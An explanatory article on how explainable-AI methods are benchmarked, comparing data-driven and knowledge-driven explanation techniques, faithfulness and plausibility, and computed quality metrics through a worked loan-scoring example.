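# Benchmarks for Explainable AI: Computed Quality Scores and Data-Driven and Knowledge-Driven Explanations

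## What it means to benchmark an explanation

Explainable AI (XAI) is machine learning research that tries to explain, in terms people can understand, why a model produced a particular output. Interest in it grew with deep learning, because a deep neural network computes its output from millions of learned numbers that a person can't read as reasons. Researchers have since published many techniques for explaining such models, but two techniques may give conflicting explanations for the same model and input, as Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications that proposed ways of scoring explanations by computer. A benchmark is a fixed set of data, models, metrics and reporting rules that researchers use to compare the techniques and try to establish which explanations to believe.

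### Models, predictions and explanations

A model here is a function that a computer has fitted to data. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and returns a prediction, which may be a category, a probability or a score. An explanation is an output, such as a set of importance scores, a rule or a sentence, that shows a person why the model made that prediction. The procedure that produces explanations is an explanation method. Usage varies, and Dembinsky and colleagues call the procedure the "explanation" and its output the "explanans".

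Take an invented loan model with three features, each of which is 0 or 1: income (1 if it is high enough for the lender), employment (1 if the applicant has a steady job) and repayment history (1 if the applicant repaid earlier loans on time). The model computes the score

s = 0.1 + 0.5 × income × employment + 0.3 × repayment history

An applicant with all three features at 1 scores 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.9. Removing only the steady job makes the product of income and employment 0 and lowers the score to 0.4, while removing only the repayment record lowers it to 0.6. Income and employment raise the score only when both are present, and explanation methods differ in how they divide the shared 0.5 between them.

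A local explanation accounts for a single prediction, while a global explanation accounts for the whole model. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) connect local explanations with the need to justify a specific decision, such as a rejected loan application, and connect global explanations with scientific understanding or the search for bias. For the applicant with a good income, a good repayment record and no steady job, a correct local explanation would be that the repayment record added 0.3 and the income added nothing. A correct global explanation would be that income helps only applicants with a steady job.

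Some models, such as the loan formula or a short decision tree, have a built-in explanation because a person can read the model directly. Other models need a post-hoc method, which explains them after training. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) treats built-in interpretability as a claim that researchers must verify like any other. Its example is attention, a mechanism by which language models weight the words of their input. Researchers had taken these weights as a ready-made explanation until later work cast doubt on whether they reflect how the model decides.

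Explanations also differ in form. Dembinsky and colleagues distinguish five types:

- A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its importance to the output; for an image, the result is a saliency map, drawn as a heatmap.
- A concept explanation describes the output through higher-level properties that people recognise, such as a visual pattern.
- An example explanation presents cases, such as a typical member of a class or a counterfactual, which is a minimal change to the input that would alter the prediction.
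- A surrogate model is a simple model, often a decision tree or a set of rules, that imitates the complex one.
- A natural language explanation is a text that justifies the prediction.

Some types of explanation have far more metrics than others. Dembinsky and colleagues sort the published metrics into 41 groups, of which 25 apply to feature attributions. They found only two of the groups used in published work on natural language explanations.

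### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark needs input data, trained models whose predictions on that data are to be explained, and a set of explanation methods to compare. It also needs metrics, which compute a quality score for an explanation without asking people, and rules for combining and reporting the scores.

*Benchmarking eXplainable AI* (Le, Nauta and colleagues, 2023) surveys 17 software toolkits, including some working benchmarks. XAI-Bench lets a user run six feature attribution methods on synthetic data from the command line, and OpenXAI has a public leaderboard to which developers submit their scores. The survey also explains why the models should be held fixed: what a user sees depends on both the model and the explanation method, and the two contributions are hard to separate. If one team explains a good model and another a poor one, a difference between their results may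 have nothing to do with the methods.

The rules for combining scores are the least settled part of a benchmark. Researchers have proposed scaling each score by its theoretical limits, comparing it with the score of a random or a perfect explanation, and merging several scores into a weighted sum or a harmonic mean. Dembinsky and colleagues find no consensus among these proposals and note that few metrics come with a threshold above which an explanation counts as good. For reporting results, *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) proposes an "explainability card", a standard form with one section that describes the method and another that lists its scores.

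### Three kinds of evaluation

Computed metrics are only one way of judging an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by who takes part and what the participants do.

In application-grounded evaluation, domain experts do the real task or part of it. For the loan model, loan officers would decide applications with and without the explanations, and the researcher would count how many of the model's errors the officers caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding comparison with how much explanations written by people help others do the same task.

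Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simplified task. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation (forward simulation), or work out what would have to change for the model to give a different output.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no human participants. A program computes a proxy for the quality of an explanation, such as the number of features in the explanation or the change in the loan score when the program sets employment to 0. Benchmark metrics fall into this category.

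Researchers disagree about how far proxies can be relied on without user studies. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or explanation in question. Whether a shorter explanation is easier to use, for example, is an empirical question. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, collect the arguments against depending on user studies. Small changes of settings can generate thousands of different explanations, far more than participants could judge, and critics hold that the results of user studies are rarely replicable. Participants also tend to favour simple explanations close to what they already expected, which penalises methods that report something true but unexpected about the model.

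### Faithfulness and plausibility

This last argument rests on the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness, which some researchers call fidelity or correctness, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what people or experts expect. Jacovi and Goldberg show that an explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Developers can train a text generator on explanations that people have written, and it will then produce convincing reasons for a model's decisions, with no guarantee that they reflect how the model made those decisions. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in a courtroom, where a judge might rely on it to assess a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

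Dembinsky and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an image model that labels a photograph as a bird, and a heatmap of the regions that supposedly decided the label. If the heatmap highlights the bird, either the model relies on the bird and the heatmap is correct, or the model relies on something irrelevant, such as the branch, and the heatmap is wrong. If the heatmap highlights the branch, either the model relies on the branch and the heatmap has exposed a flaw, or the model relies on the bird and the heatmap is wrong. The model and the explanation can each be sound or flawed, which makes four cases, and each heatmap fits two of them. A viewer who judges by appearance will trust the heatmap on the bird and distrust the one on the branch. By Dembinsky and colleagues' count, this viewer is right only when both the model and the explanation are sound. The more serious mistake is to trust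 a flawed model because an unfaithful heatmap looks right.

Inspecting the heatmap more closely does not show whether it reflects the model, because the viewer is comparing it with what they know about birds. Nauta and colleagues cite an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues in which saliency maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines in an image without using the model. Most people would expect an explanation of "bird" to highlight the bird's outline, so the edge detector's output could look like a good explanation.

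The loan model is a small example of the same problem. A loan officer who expects repayment history to matter most will find an explanation that ranks it first sensible. For the applicant who scores 0.9, that explanation is wrong, because losing the repayment record lowers the score by 0.3, while losing either the income or the job lowers it by 0.5. Anyone can check this against the loan model's formula, but a neural network's formula is too long to read.

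An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would come to trust the predictions with the more sensible highlights and so make better decisions, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should use neither people's ratings of explanations nor human labels of the right answer. They also expect no method to be faithful in every case, since any explanation simplifies, so they call for measuring degrees of faithfulness rather than giving a yes or no.

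Nobody can observe a large model's reasoning directly, so any evidence that an explanation is faithful must be indirect. Different tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

### From hand-picked examples to measurement

For years, papers usually supported a new explanation method with a few examples that looked convincing, and often with nothing else. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve large conferences between 2014 and 2020. In 33% of them, the only evaluation was anecdotal, meaning that the paper just showed individual examples. About 58% contained a quantitative evaluation and 22% a user study, and fewer than a quarter of the user studies involved domain experts.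 Of the papers with a quantitative evaluation, 73 tested only one property, often the explanation's agreement with prior knowledge, which is again a test of plausibility.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 617 papers on explainability from three machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. In 56% of the papers, the researchers claimed to have tested faithfulness, and only 11% included a user study. A language model read the papers and answered the survey's questions. Its answers agreed with the team's own in 88% of a sample of 25, which is too small for a strong check. The survey also recorded researchers' claims without assessing whether their tests were sound.

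In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found a far lower rate of studies with people, 128 of 18,254 papers (0.7%). They searched titles and abstracts for phrases like "user evaluation", so they missed papers that mentioned a user study only in the body. Their total also includes papers that proposed no explanation method. The 22%, 11% and 0.7% figures do not show a decline over time.

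Moshkovitz and colleagues questioned 34 researchers and practitioners. Of these, 44.1% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a challenge, and 23.5% had either assumed faithfulness or not evaluated it.

### Twelve properties and seven desiderata

If an explanation must do more than look right, researchers need a list of other properties to check. Nauta and colleagues proposed twelve, called the Co-12 because each name begins with "Co". They assign each property to an explanation's content, its presentation or its user. *EXCODER* (2026), a study of time-series classification, draws on the Co-12 to choose its metrics. Dembinsky and colleagues compared the Co-12 with several other lists and arrived at seven desiderata, keeping only those that a program could in principle measure. They use the term "fidelity" for faithfulness.

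| Desideratum (Dembinsky and colleagues) | Requirement | Overlapping Co-12 properties (Nauta and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Parsimony | The explanation is brief and simple | Compactness (small size); covariate complexity (features that people understand) |
| Plausibility | The explanation fits human expectations | Coherence (agreement with prior knowledge); contrastivity (why this outcome and not another) |
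| Fidelity | The explanation reflects the model's true reasoning | Correctness (nothing but the truth); completeness (the whole truth) |
| Continuity | Similar cases receive similar explanations | Continuity |
| Consistency | Repeated runs on one case give the same explanation | Consistency |
| Coverage | Every case receives an explanation | None |
| Efficiency | The method is fast and works with many kinds of model | None |

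Four of the Co-12 properties have no row of their own. Composition (the explanation's format) and controllability (whether a user can adjust the explanation) concern presentation and interaction. Dembinsky and colleagues treat confidence (whether the explanation includes a measure of certainty) as additional information, not a general requirement. They regard context (how well the explanation fits a particular user's needs) as mostly a matter of plausibility and otherwise too subjective to compute.

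Merging correctness and completeness is easy to defend with the loan model. An explanation that lists income and repayment history for the applicant at 0.9 contains nothing false, but it omits employment, so a reader would wrongly conclude that income counts even without a job. Nauta and colleagues' placement of contrastivity is less obvious, since they class it as a property of content rather than of the user's expectations.

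The two lists differ in substance on consistency. Nauta and colleagues include a requirement that methods that look only at inputs and outputs give the same explanation for two models whose outputs always match. The loan formula and a table listing its score for each of the eight combinations of the three features are two such models. Dembinsky and colleagues leave this requirement out, on the grounds that models can reach the same prediction in different ways.

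They also rank the desiderata loosely, with fidelity first, because without it any explanation would do. Most of the others are easy to satisfy trivially. For example, a method that returned "good income" for every loan applicant would be brief, instant and consistent, but it would be false for an applicant without a steady job.

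## Explanations drawn from data and explanations drawn from knowledge

*A Survey of Data-driven and Knowledge-aware eXplainable AI* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2020) divides explanation methods into two families according to the material they work from. A data-driven method builds its explanation from the task's data. A knowledge-aware method, which other researchers call knowledge-driven, also uses knowledge from outside the task. Typical sources are an ontology (a formal description of a field's concepts and how they relate), a knowledge graph (a store of facts in which named relations link entities) and rules written by experts.

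The survey by Li and colleagues, printed in 2022, favours explanations drawn from data, on the grounds that acquiring extra knowledge is expensive and the data already contain much of the causal information an explanation needs. *Knowledge-based XAI through CBR* (Weber, Shrestha and Johs, 2021) starts from nearly the opposite hypothesis, that people need more varied information to understand a decision than a model needs to make it. The loan model needs only three binary values. An applicant may want to know why the lender ignores a good income without a steady job, and those values don't explain that.

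The terms are also used to describe the system that needs explaining. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a systematic review, applies "knowledge-driven" to approaches that capture an expert's knowledge and logic, as the expert systems of earlier decades did. Li and colleagues use the label for the explanation instead, so a knowledge-driven method in their sense can explain an ordinary neural network.

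### Removing features and sharing the credit

Occlusion is the simplest data-driven method. A program runs the model on an input, replaces one feature with a neutral value, runs the model again and records how far the score falls. In an image, the neutral value might be a grey patch. In the loan model, it can be 0, the value for an applicant who lacks the feature.

For the applicant who scores 0.9, a feature's occlusion value is how much the score falls when only that feature is removed. The values are 0.5 for income, 0.5 for employment and 0.3 for repayment history. They add up to 1.3, although the applicant scores only 0.8 more than someone with none of the features. Occlusion counts the shared 0.5 twice because losing either income or employment removes all of it.

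Shapley values avoid the double counting. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payout fairly among players who earned it together. Here the features are the players and the rise in the score is the payout. The calculation starts with every feature at 0 and restores the features one at a time, measuring how much each adds to the score. Since that amount depends on the order, a feature's Shapley value is its average over all possible orders.

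| Order of restoring the features | Income adds | Employment adds | History adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, employment, history | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Income, history, employment | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Employment, income, history | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Employment, history, income | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| History, income, employment | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| History, employment, income | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3 |

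For n features, the general formula for the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the model's score when only the features in S keep their real values. For income, the two sets that contain employment each contribute 0.5, weighted by 1/6 (employment alone) and 1/3 (employment and history). The other sets contribute nothing, so the total is 0.25.

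Occlusion therefore ranks repayment history last, while Shapley values rank it first. Both calculations are correct. Occlusion measures the loss from removing one feature and keeping the others, and by that measure income and employment each matter more than history. Shapley values divide the whole 0.8 among the features, so income and employment split the 0.5 they produce jointly.

The division also discards information, so a reader who sees only the Shapley values cannot always tell two lenders' scoring formulas apart. A different lender might use the score 0.1 + 0.25 × income + 0.25 × employment + 0.3 × history. The applicant with all three features would again score 0.9 and receive the same Shapley values, but losing the job would now lower the score by 0.25 instead of 0.5.

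Exact Shapley values are also slow to compute, because the number of feature combinations grows from eight with three features to more than a billion with thirty. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) is a framework for estimating the values. *EXplainable Neural-Symbolic Learning (X-NeSyL) methodology to fuse deep learning representations* (Díaz-Rodríguez, Lamas and colleagues, 2021) notes that researchers usually apply SHAP to a network's intermediate features rather than directly to an image's pixels. The paper also describes DeepLIFT as a fast approximation of Shapley values that compares an input with a reference, such as a black image.

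### Local surrogates and gradients

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model to a complex model's behaviour around one input. For an image, it divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies with some patches greyed out and runs the complex model on each copy. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original, and presents the patches with the largest coefficients.

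For the loan model the copies are just the eight combinations of features. If all eight count equally, the best-fitting linear formula is

s ≈ −0.025 + 0.25 × income + 0.25 × employment + 0.3 × history

Its coefficients happen to equal the Shapley values, though the fit is imperfect and gives the applicant 0.775 instead of 0.9. Now suppose that each feature set to 0 cuts a copy's weight to a quarter, so that copies close to the applicant dominate. The coefficients of income and employment rise to 0.4 while history stays at 0.3, so the ranking reverses even though the model and the applicant are unchanged. Which feature looks most important therefore depends on how large a neighbourhood counts as "local". As the neighbourhood shrinks further, the coefficients approach the occlusion values.

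Integrated gradients requires access to the model's internal mathematics. A gradient is the rate at which the score changes as one feature changes slightly. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline input to the real one, averages each feature's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the total change in that feature:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dt

F is the model, x is the real input and x′ is the baseline. Along the straight line from x′ to x, all three features equal t, which rises from 0 to 1. The gradient for income is 0.5 × employment, or 0.5t, which averages 0.25 over the line, so income gets 0.25. Employment also gets 0.25, and history gets 0.3. Using only the gradient at the end of the line would give 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, the same as the occlusion values.

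Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues describe two axioms behind the method. Sensitivity requires that if an input and its baseline differ in only one feature and their predictions differ, that feature receives a non-zero value. Implementation invariance, which is close to the consistency requirement in the Co-12, requires equal attributions for networks whose outputs always match. The axioms rule out some arbitrary results but don't determine which baseline to use. The line from baseline to input may also pass through inputs that never occur, such as the loan model's midpoint, an applicant with half a steady job.

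The attributions for the applicant who scores 0.9 are:

| Method | Income | Employment | History | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Shapley values | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Linear surrogate, equal weights | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Linear surrogate, weights favouring close copies | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

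Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) produces saliency maps for convolutional neural networks, image models whose layers scan a picture for learned patterns. Each pattern has a feature map, a coarse grid that records where the pattern occurs. For the class "bird", Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the bird score with respect to each feature map and averages it into a single weight for that map. It then adds the weighted maps, keeps the positive values and stretches the result over the picture as a heatmap. If the bird score rises with a feather pattern, the heatmap highlights the feathered regions. CAM, an earlier technique, worked only on networks with a particular architecture, but Grad-CAM doesn't require redesigning or retraining the network. The heatmap is only as fine as the grid, and it shows where the network responded but not which pattern it responded to.

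### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would reverse a decision. Suppose the lender approves any score of at least 0.5. The applicant with a good income, a good repayment record and no steady job scores 0.4, so the lender rejects the application. With a steady job, the score would be 0.9. The counterfactual explanation is that the lender would have approved the application if the applicant had had a steady job.

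The applicant's employment is already 0, so occlusion with a replacement value of 0 changes nothing and gives employment a value of 0. Employment's Shapley value is also 0. Both methods would assign 0.3 to the repayment record and miss the lack of a job, which decided the case. Occlusion would detect it only with a replacement value of 1, which would give employment −0.5.

The applicant who scores 0.9 would be rejected after losing either the income or the job, but not after losing only the repayment record. The smallest counterfactuals therefore change income or employment and never history, the feature with the highest Shapley value.

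There are two equally small counterfactuals here, and a model with many features may have a great many. Some will be useless, such as advice to become ten years younger. *Harnessing Prior Knowledge for Explainable Machine Learning*, an overview by Beckh, Müller and colleagues, lists finding changes that are both small and plausible among the main difficulties. It describes work by Mothilal and colleagues in which users set a feasible range for each feature before the search begins. The method then uses information that the model and its data did not supply.

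### Why researchers add outside knowledge

Beckh and colleagues give two reasons for drawing explanations from knowledge as well as data. First, an attribution shows which features mattered but not why, so users have to put the numbers in context themselves. A clinician may be able to do this with a list of lab values, but a lay person may not, and hardly anyone can do it with the raw samples of an audio signal. Second, a data-driven explanation can't provide insight beyond the data at hand.

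Beckh and colleagues sort research by the point at which knowledge comes in. Researchers can build knowledge into the model through its training data, architecture or training objective, or use it to check the finished model's output. They can also build it into the explanation method and leave the model unchanged, or inspect explanations to find the model's faults and then correct them. According to Beckh and colleagues, Li and colleagues instead divide knowledge-aware methods into those that use general knowledge and those that use knowledge-based models, which gives little guidance on how to integrate the knowledge.

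Where knowledge is added matters for faithfulness. Using it only in the explanation leaves the model unchanged, so the explanation can be checked against that model, while using it in the model changes what is being explained.

### Decision trees with an ontology

The Trepan algorithm extracts a decision tree from a neural network. Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues extended it into Trepan Reloaded, which uses an ontology to influence which features appear in the tree (*Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, 2021).

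Ordinary Trepan treats the network as an oracle that can label any example. It labels its training examples with the network's predictions, then looks for the question that best separates the predicted classes, as measured by information gain, the reduction in entropy (uncertainty about the class). Because decision trees usually run short of examples in their lower branches, Trepan generates new ones that fit the branch's conditions and has the network label them. It expands the most promising branch first and stops when nearly all the examples in each branch belong to one class or the tree reaches a size limit.

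With the loan model's threshold of 0.5, the lender approves two of the eight combinations, those with both income and employment. The entropy of these decisions is 0.81 bits. Asking about income splits the combinations into a group of four with no approvals and a group of four with two, which cuts the entropy to 0.5 bits, a gain of 0.31. Asking about employment gives the same gain, and asking about repayment history gives none. Asking about income and then employment reproduces all eight decisions.

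An ontology can give a reason to put income before employment, or the reverse, where the data give none. Trepan Reloaded adjusts the measure of gain to prefer features tied to more general concepts, on the hypothesis that people understand these more easily. The method measures how general a concept is using the more specific concepts beneath it in the ontology. The example ontology for loans places "gender" under "quality" and "quality" under "entity", and defines "loan applicant" as a person who has applied for a loan.

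The preference can conflict with accuracy. A rule that looked only at generality might start the loan tree with repayment history. A tree limited to two questions would then match the model on six of the eight combinations. Trepan Reloaded keeps and extends information gain. Confalonieri and colleagues report little loss in fidelity, which they define as the percentage of examples on which the tree and the network agree. They also report that participants in a user study understood the new trees better in finance and medicine tasks.

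The percentage measures how often the tree gives the same answer as the network. It doesn't show that they reach their answers in the same way, so a tree with high fidelity in this sense can still misrepresent how the network works.

An ontology also has to fit the data. *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI* (2023) lists aligning a model's data with semantic knowledge as one of the main challenges. For instance, someone has to decide whether a column headed "employment" corresponds to the concept of having a job, having a permanent contract or having worked for a certain time.

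### A medical ontology and the choice of perturbations

Doctor XAI uses its ontology at an earlier step. Panigutti, Perotti and Pedreschi (2020) designed it to explain Doctor AI, a neural network that predicts the diagnoses at a patient's next visit from the patient's history of diagnoses. Doctor AI's creators trained it on the records of 260,000 patients. Each history is a list of visits, and each visit is a list of codes from ICD-9, a hierarchical classification of diseases.

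Like LIME, Doctor XAI builds a neighbourhood of artificial cases around the case to be explained. Random changes work badly with diagnosis codes because they can produce combinations of diseases that no real patient would have. Counting the codes that differ is also a poor measure of distance, because it puts a broken hand as far from a broken wrist as from food poisoning.

Panigutti and colleagues use the Wu-Palmer similarity instead. For two codes c₁ and c₂ with lowest common ancestor L, in a hierarchy with root R, it is

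WuP(c₁, c₂) = 2 × d(L, R) / [ d(c₁, L) + d(c₂, L) + 2 × d(L, R) ]

where d counts the steps between two points in the hierarchy. Suppose that the broken hand and broken wrist each sit one step below a common category of fractures, and that this category is two steps below the root. Their similarity is 4 / (1 + 1 + 4), or 0.67. If a broken hand and food poisoning have only the root in common, their similarity is 0. To compare two visits, the method finds the cheapest way to edit one list of codes into the other. Changing one code into another costs 1 minus their similarity, and adding or deleting a code costs 1.

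The explanation then takes five steps:

1. The method finds the real patients whose histories are closest to the case.
2. It alters these histories, guided by the ontology, to create artificial patients.
3. Doctor AI predicts the next diagnoses of each artificial patient.
4. The method converts the histories into tables that keep information about timing, and trains a decision tree on Doctor AI's predictions.
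5. It follows the original patient's path through the tree and reports the conditions along the path as a rule.

Doctor XAI alters the neighbours' histories rather than the patient's own, because variations on one history might all get the same prediction, and a decision tree trained on them would have nothing to separate. Panigutti and colleagues compared Doctor XAI with a version that lacked the ontology and report that the ontology improved every metric they used.

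The medical knowledge determines which artificial patients the method feeds to Doctor AI, but Doctor AI makes all the predictions. If the network relies on an association that no doctor would accept, the rule can still reveal it, provided that the artificial patients vary the relevant codes. An ontology that excludes strange patients may also exclude the cases in which the network behaves strangely. Panigutti and colleagues regard how to generate meaningful artificial patients as an open question.

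### Paths through a knowledge graph

Recommender systems often incorporate knowledge before training. Beckh and colleagues describe two such systems, one by Wang and colleagues and one by Ma and colleagues. Both combine records of users' choices with existing knowledge bases, such as the film database IMDb, in a single graph of users, items and facts. A path in the graph might run from a viewer to a film she watched, then to its director, and then to another film by the same director.

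Wang and colleagues extract paths up to a fixed length between a user and a possible recommendation, and use a neural network to rate how plausible each path is. Ma and colleagues learn a weight for each rule, which is a sequence of relation types such as "watched, directed by, directed". The explanation is the path or rule that contributed most. Liu and colleagues apply a related idea to conversation, where a user can retrace the system's steps through a graph as it selected knowledge for its reply. When several connected paths support a result, the explanation can be a subgraph, the part of the graph containing those paths.

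Developers argue that these systems are explainable because the algorithm has to follow the links of the graph. This is partly right, since the path is a real part of the computation, unlike a sentence written afterwards. But a neural network still rates the paths, and a reader can't see why it preferred the shared director to a shared actor. A reader also can't tell from the path whether the graph lacks a relevant fact. If the viewer chose the film for its composer and the graph has no composers, the best available path will be about something else.

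### Expert knowledge in training

X-NeSyL, a method by Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, combines neural networks with explicit facts or rules, an approach called neural-symbolic learning. The task is to identify the architectural style of a monument from a photograph of its façade. Experts supply a knowledge graph that records which architectural elements belong to each style.

The model, EXPLANet, first detects elements such as arches and windows in the photograph, then predicts the style from them. A user can therefore read the explanation in terms of parts of a building. The second component, SHAP-Backprop, uses Shapley analysis during training to calculate how much each element contributed to the predicted style, and compares these contributions with the experts' graph. If an element counts towards a style that the experts say it doesn't belong to, a misattribution function adds a penalty,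 and training adjusts the model to reduce the penalty.

Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues report that their method performs 3.6% better than MonuNet, an earlier model for the same dataset. They also report closer agreement with the graph, measured with a metric they designed for the purpose. The performance figure is for the whole method, so it doesn't separate the effect of the two-stage design from that of the penalty.

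Agreement with the experts is weak evidence here that the explanation is faithful, since training rewarded that agreement directly. The penalty also depends on the attribution method. Suppose loan experts believe repayment history should count for more than employment. The loan model already satisfies this rule under Shapley values, which are 0.3 for repayment history and 0.25 for employment, but violates it under occlusion values, which are 0.3 and 0.5. Only a penalty based on occlusion would therefore push the model to change.

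### When the model contradicts the knowledge

Explanations matter most when the model has learned something that experts would reject. Beckh and colleagues describe an image classifier that identified horses by a photographer's watermark, which appeared in the corner of most of the horse pictures. A saliency map that highlights the watermark exposes the fault, as a heatmap on the branch could for the bird model. The map doesn't draw on any knowledge of horses, but a person needs that knowledge to see that the highlighted region is wrong.

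Methods that bring knowledge in earlier treat such a contradiction differently.

| Method | Where knowledge enters | What comes from the model | Result of a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trepan Reloaded | Choice of features in the tree | The label of every example | The tree can show it, if the preferred features express it |
| Doctor XAI | Choice of neighbours and perturbations | The label of every artificial patient | The rule can show it, if the artificial patients cover it |
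| Knowledge-graph recommenders | Training data and possible reasons | The weights of paths or rules | The system can't give a reason outside the graph |
| X-NeSyL | Vocabulary of parts and training penalty | The contribution of each part | Training pushes the model towards the experts' view |
| Selection of explanation categories | Vocabulary and presentation | The input and the output | The explanation may conceal it |

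The last row describes the proposal by Weber and colleagues. Experts first define categories of explanation. A second system takes the model's input and output, plus extra features from domain knowledge, and selects the category that fits based on earlier cases. The resulting explanation may be sensible and easy to understand. But because the second system doesn't examine how the model reached its output, two models that gave the same answer for different reasons would receive the same explanation, even if one of them had relied on a watermark.

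Correcting the model is often the right response to a contradiction. Beckh and colleagues describe how Ross and colleagues asked experts to mark parts of the input that a model should ignore, and penalised the model for responding to them. Rieger and colleagues used a similar penalty to force a model trained on skin cancer images to ignore coloured patches beside the lesions. The patches appeared in only one class, so a model could use them as a shortcut, although they carry no information about the lesion.

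Expert knowledge can also be wrong or incomplete, and a model may have found a real pattern that is missing from the ontology. A penalty for departing from the ontology applies to such a pattern just as it does to a shortcut. A data-driven explanation shows either one, but this helps only if the reader knows enough to tell which it is.

Beckh and colleagues support the use of outside knowledge but warn against using it to make a model "appear more plausible". Explanations computed after training are approximations, even when they draw on an intelligible source of knowledge. They think the danger is greater for knowledge-driven methods and call for standard tests to ensure that gains in plausibility don't reduce faithfulness. Few of the papers they reviewed measured the quality of explanations, and those that did had no agreed measure. They could not say which kinds of knowledge work best,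 or where it is best to introduce them.

The two families also require different things of their users. A data-driven method needs access to the model, a replacement value or baseline, and enough computing time, and it can fail because of artificial inputs or arbitrary settings. A knowledge-driven method usually has the same requirements, but it also needs a source of knowledge that covers the field and a correct mapping from the data to the source's concepts. An error in the source or the mapping can go unnoticed because the explanation reads so well.

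### Concepts and other borderline cases

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Kim and colleagues developed, is hard to place in either family. To find out whether an image model relies on stripes to recognise zebras, a user collects pictures of striped things and random pictures. The program records the network's internal activations for both sets and trains a linear classifier to tell them apart. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents "stripes" inside the network. For each zebra picture, the program tests whether a small step in that direction raises the zebra score, and it reports the share of pictures for which it does.

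People choose the concept and supply the examples, so the vocabulary comes from outside the task, but the score comes entirely from the model. If the network doesn't use stripes, a user's belief that stripes define a zebra won't raise the score by itself. But if most of the striped pictures show animals on grass, the direction may represent grass as much as stripes. The method also gives no information about concepts that nobody thought to test.

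*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Banking and Financial Services* (Hanif, 2021) relies mainly on the classification by Li and colleagues and lists TCAV as knowledge-aware but Doctor XAI as data-driven. The second label is hard to reconcile with Doctor XAI's dependence on a medical ontology. It may be a slip, since Hanif also describes Doctor XAI as a global method, while its creators present it as local. Still, both labels have some logic, because each method draws on both knowledge and the model. People choose the concepts that TCAV tests, and the scores come from the model. Doctor XAI uses an ontology to perturb the inputs, which the model then labels. A single label for each method hides this combination, so a benchmark would do better to record where knowledge enters.

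Hybrid methods make this more pressing because they add knowledge to an explanation that a data-driven method has already produced. ReEx, the method in *Semantic Reasoning from Model-Agnostic Explanations* (2021), complements existing explainers that can't use background knowledge themselves. Rabold and colleagues, in work that Beckh and colleagues review, combined LIME with inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples. Their method produces a verbal explanation that can describe how parts of an image are positioned relative to each other, which a heatmap can't do.

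*Explaining black-box text classifiers for disease-treatment information extraction* (2020) combines data and knowledge more closely. Its method divides the input space into regions, looks for combinations of terms that reliably go with a prediction, and uses medical knowledge to build the explanations. The paper reports that, for the classifiers it tested, these explanations were more accurate and interpretable than those from methods based on perturbation or rule sets.

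In a hybrid, the translation into domain concepts may be unfaithful even when the data-driven part is faithful. Suppose that a program computes the Shapley values for the approved loan applicant and passes them to an ontology that groups income and employment under "ability to repay". The program could add the values for income and employment, 0.25 each, and report that ability to repay contributed 0.5, ahead of repayment history at 0.3. The sum is correct for this applicant, and it restores the joint effect that the separate Shapley values had split. But an applicant with a good income and no job might conclude from it that income earns at least some of the 0.5, when the model gives nothing for income alone.

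## Scores computed from the model's own behaviour

Occlusion and Shapley values rank the approved loan applicant's features differently, and both calculations are correct, so a researcher needs another test to decide which ranking is the better explanation. Many metrics provide such a test without a reference answer. They examine either the explanation alone or how the model behaves when something changes.

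Dembinsky and colleagues found more than 400 metrics in the 362 papers they reviewed and merged those that work alike into 41 groups. Of these groups, 18 are meant to measure fidelity, their word for faithfulness, directly, and three more do so in part. Plausibility has 12 groups, coverage and consistency have two each, and efficiency has one. The review left out papers that only used an existing metric, so these counts reflect how many metrics have been proposed more than how often they are used. Half of the groups are based on five papers or fewer, and eight are based on a single paper.

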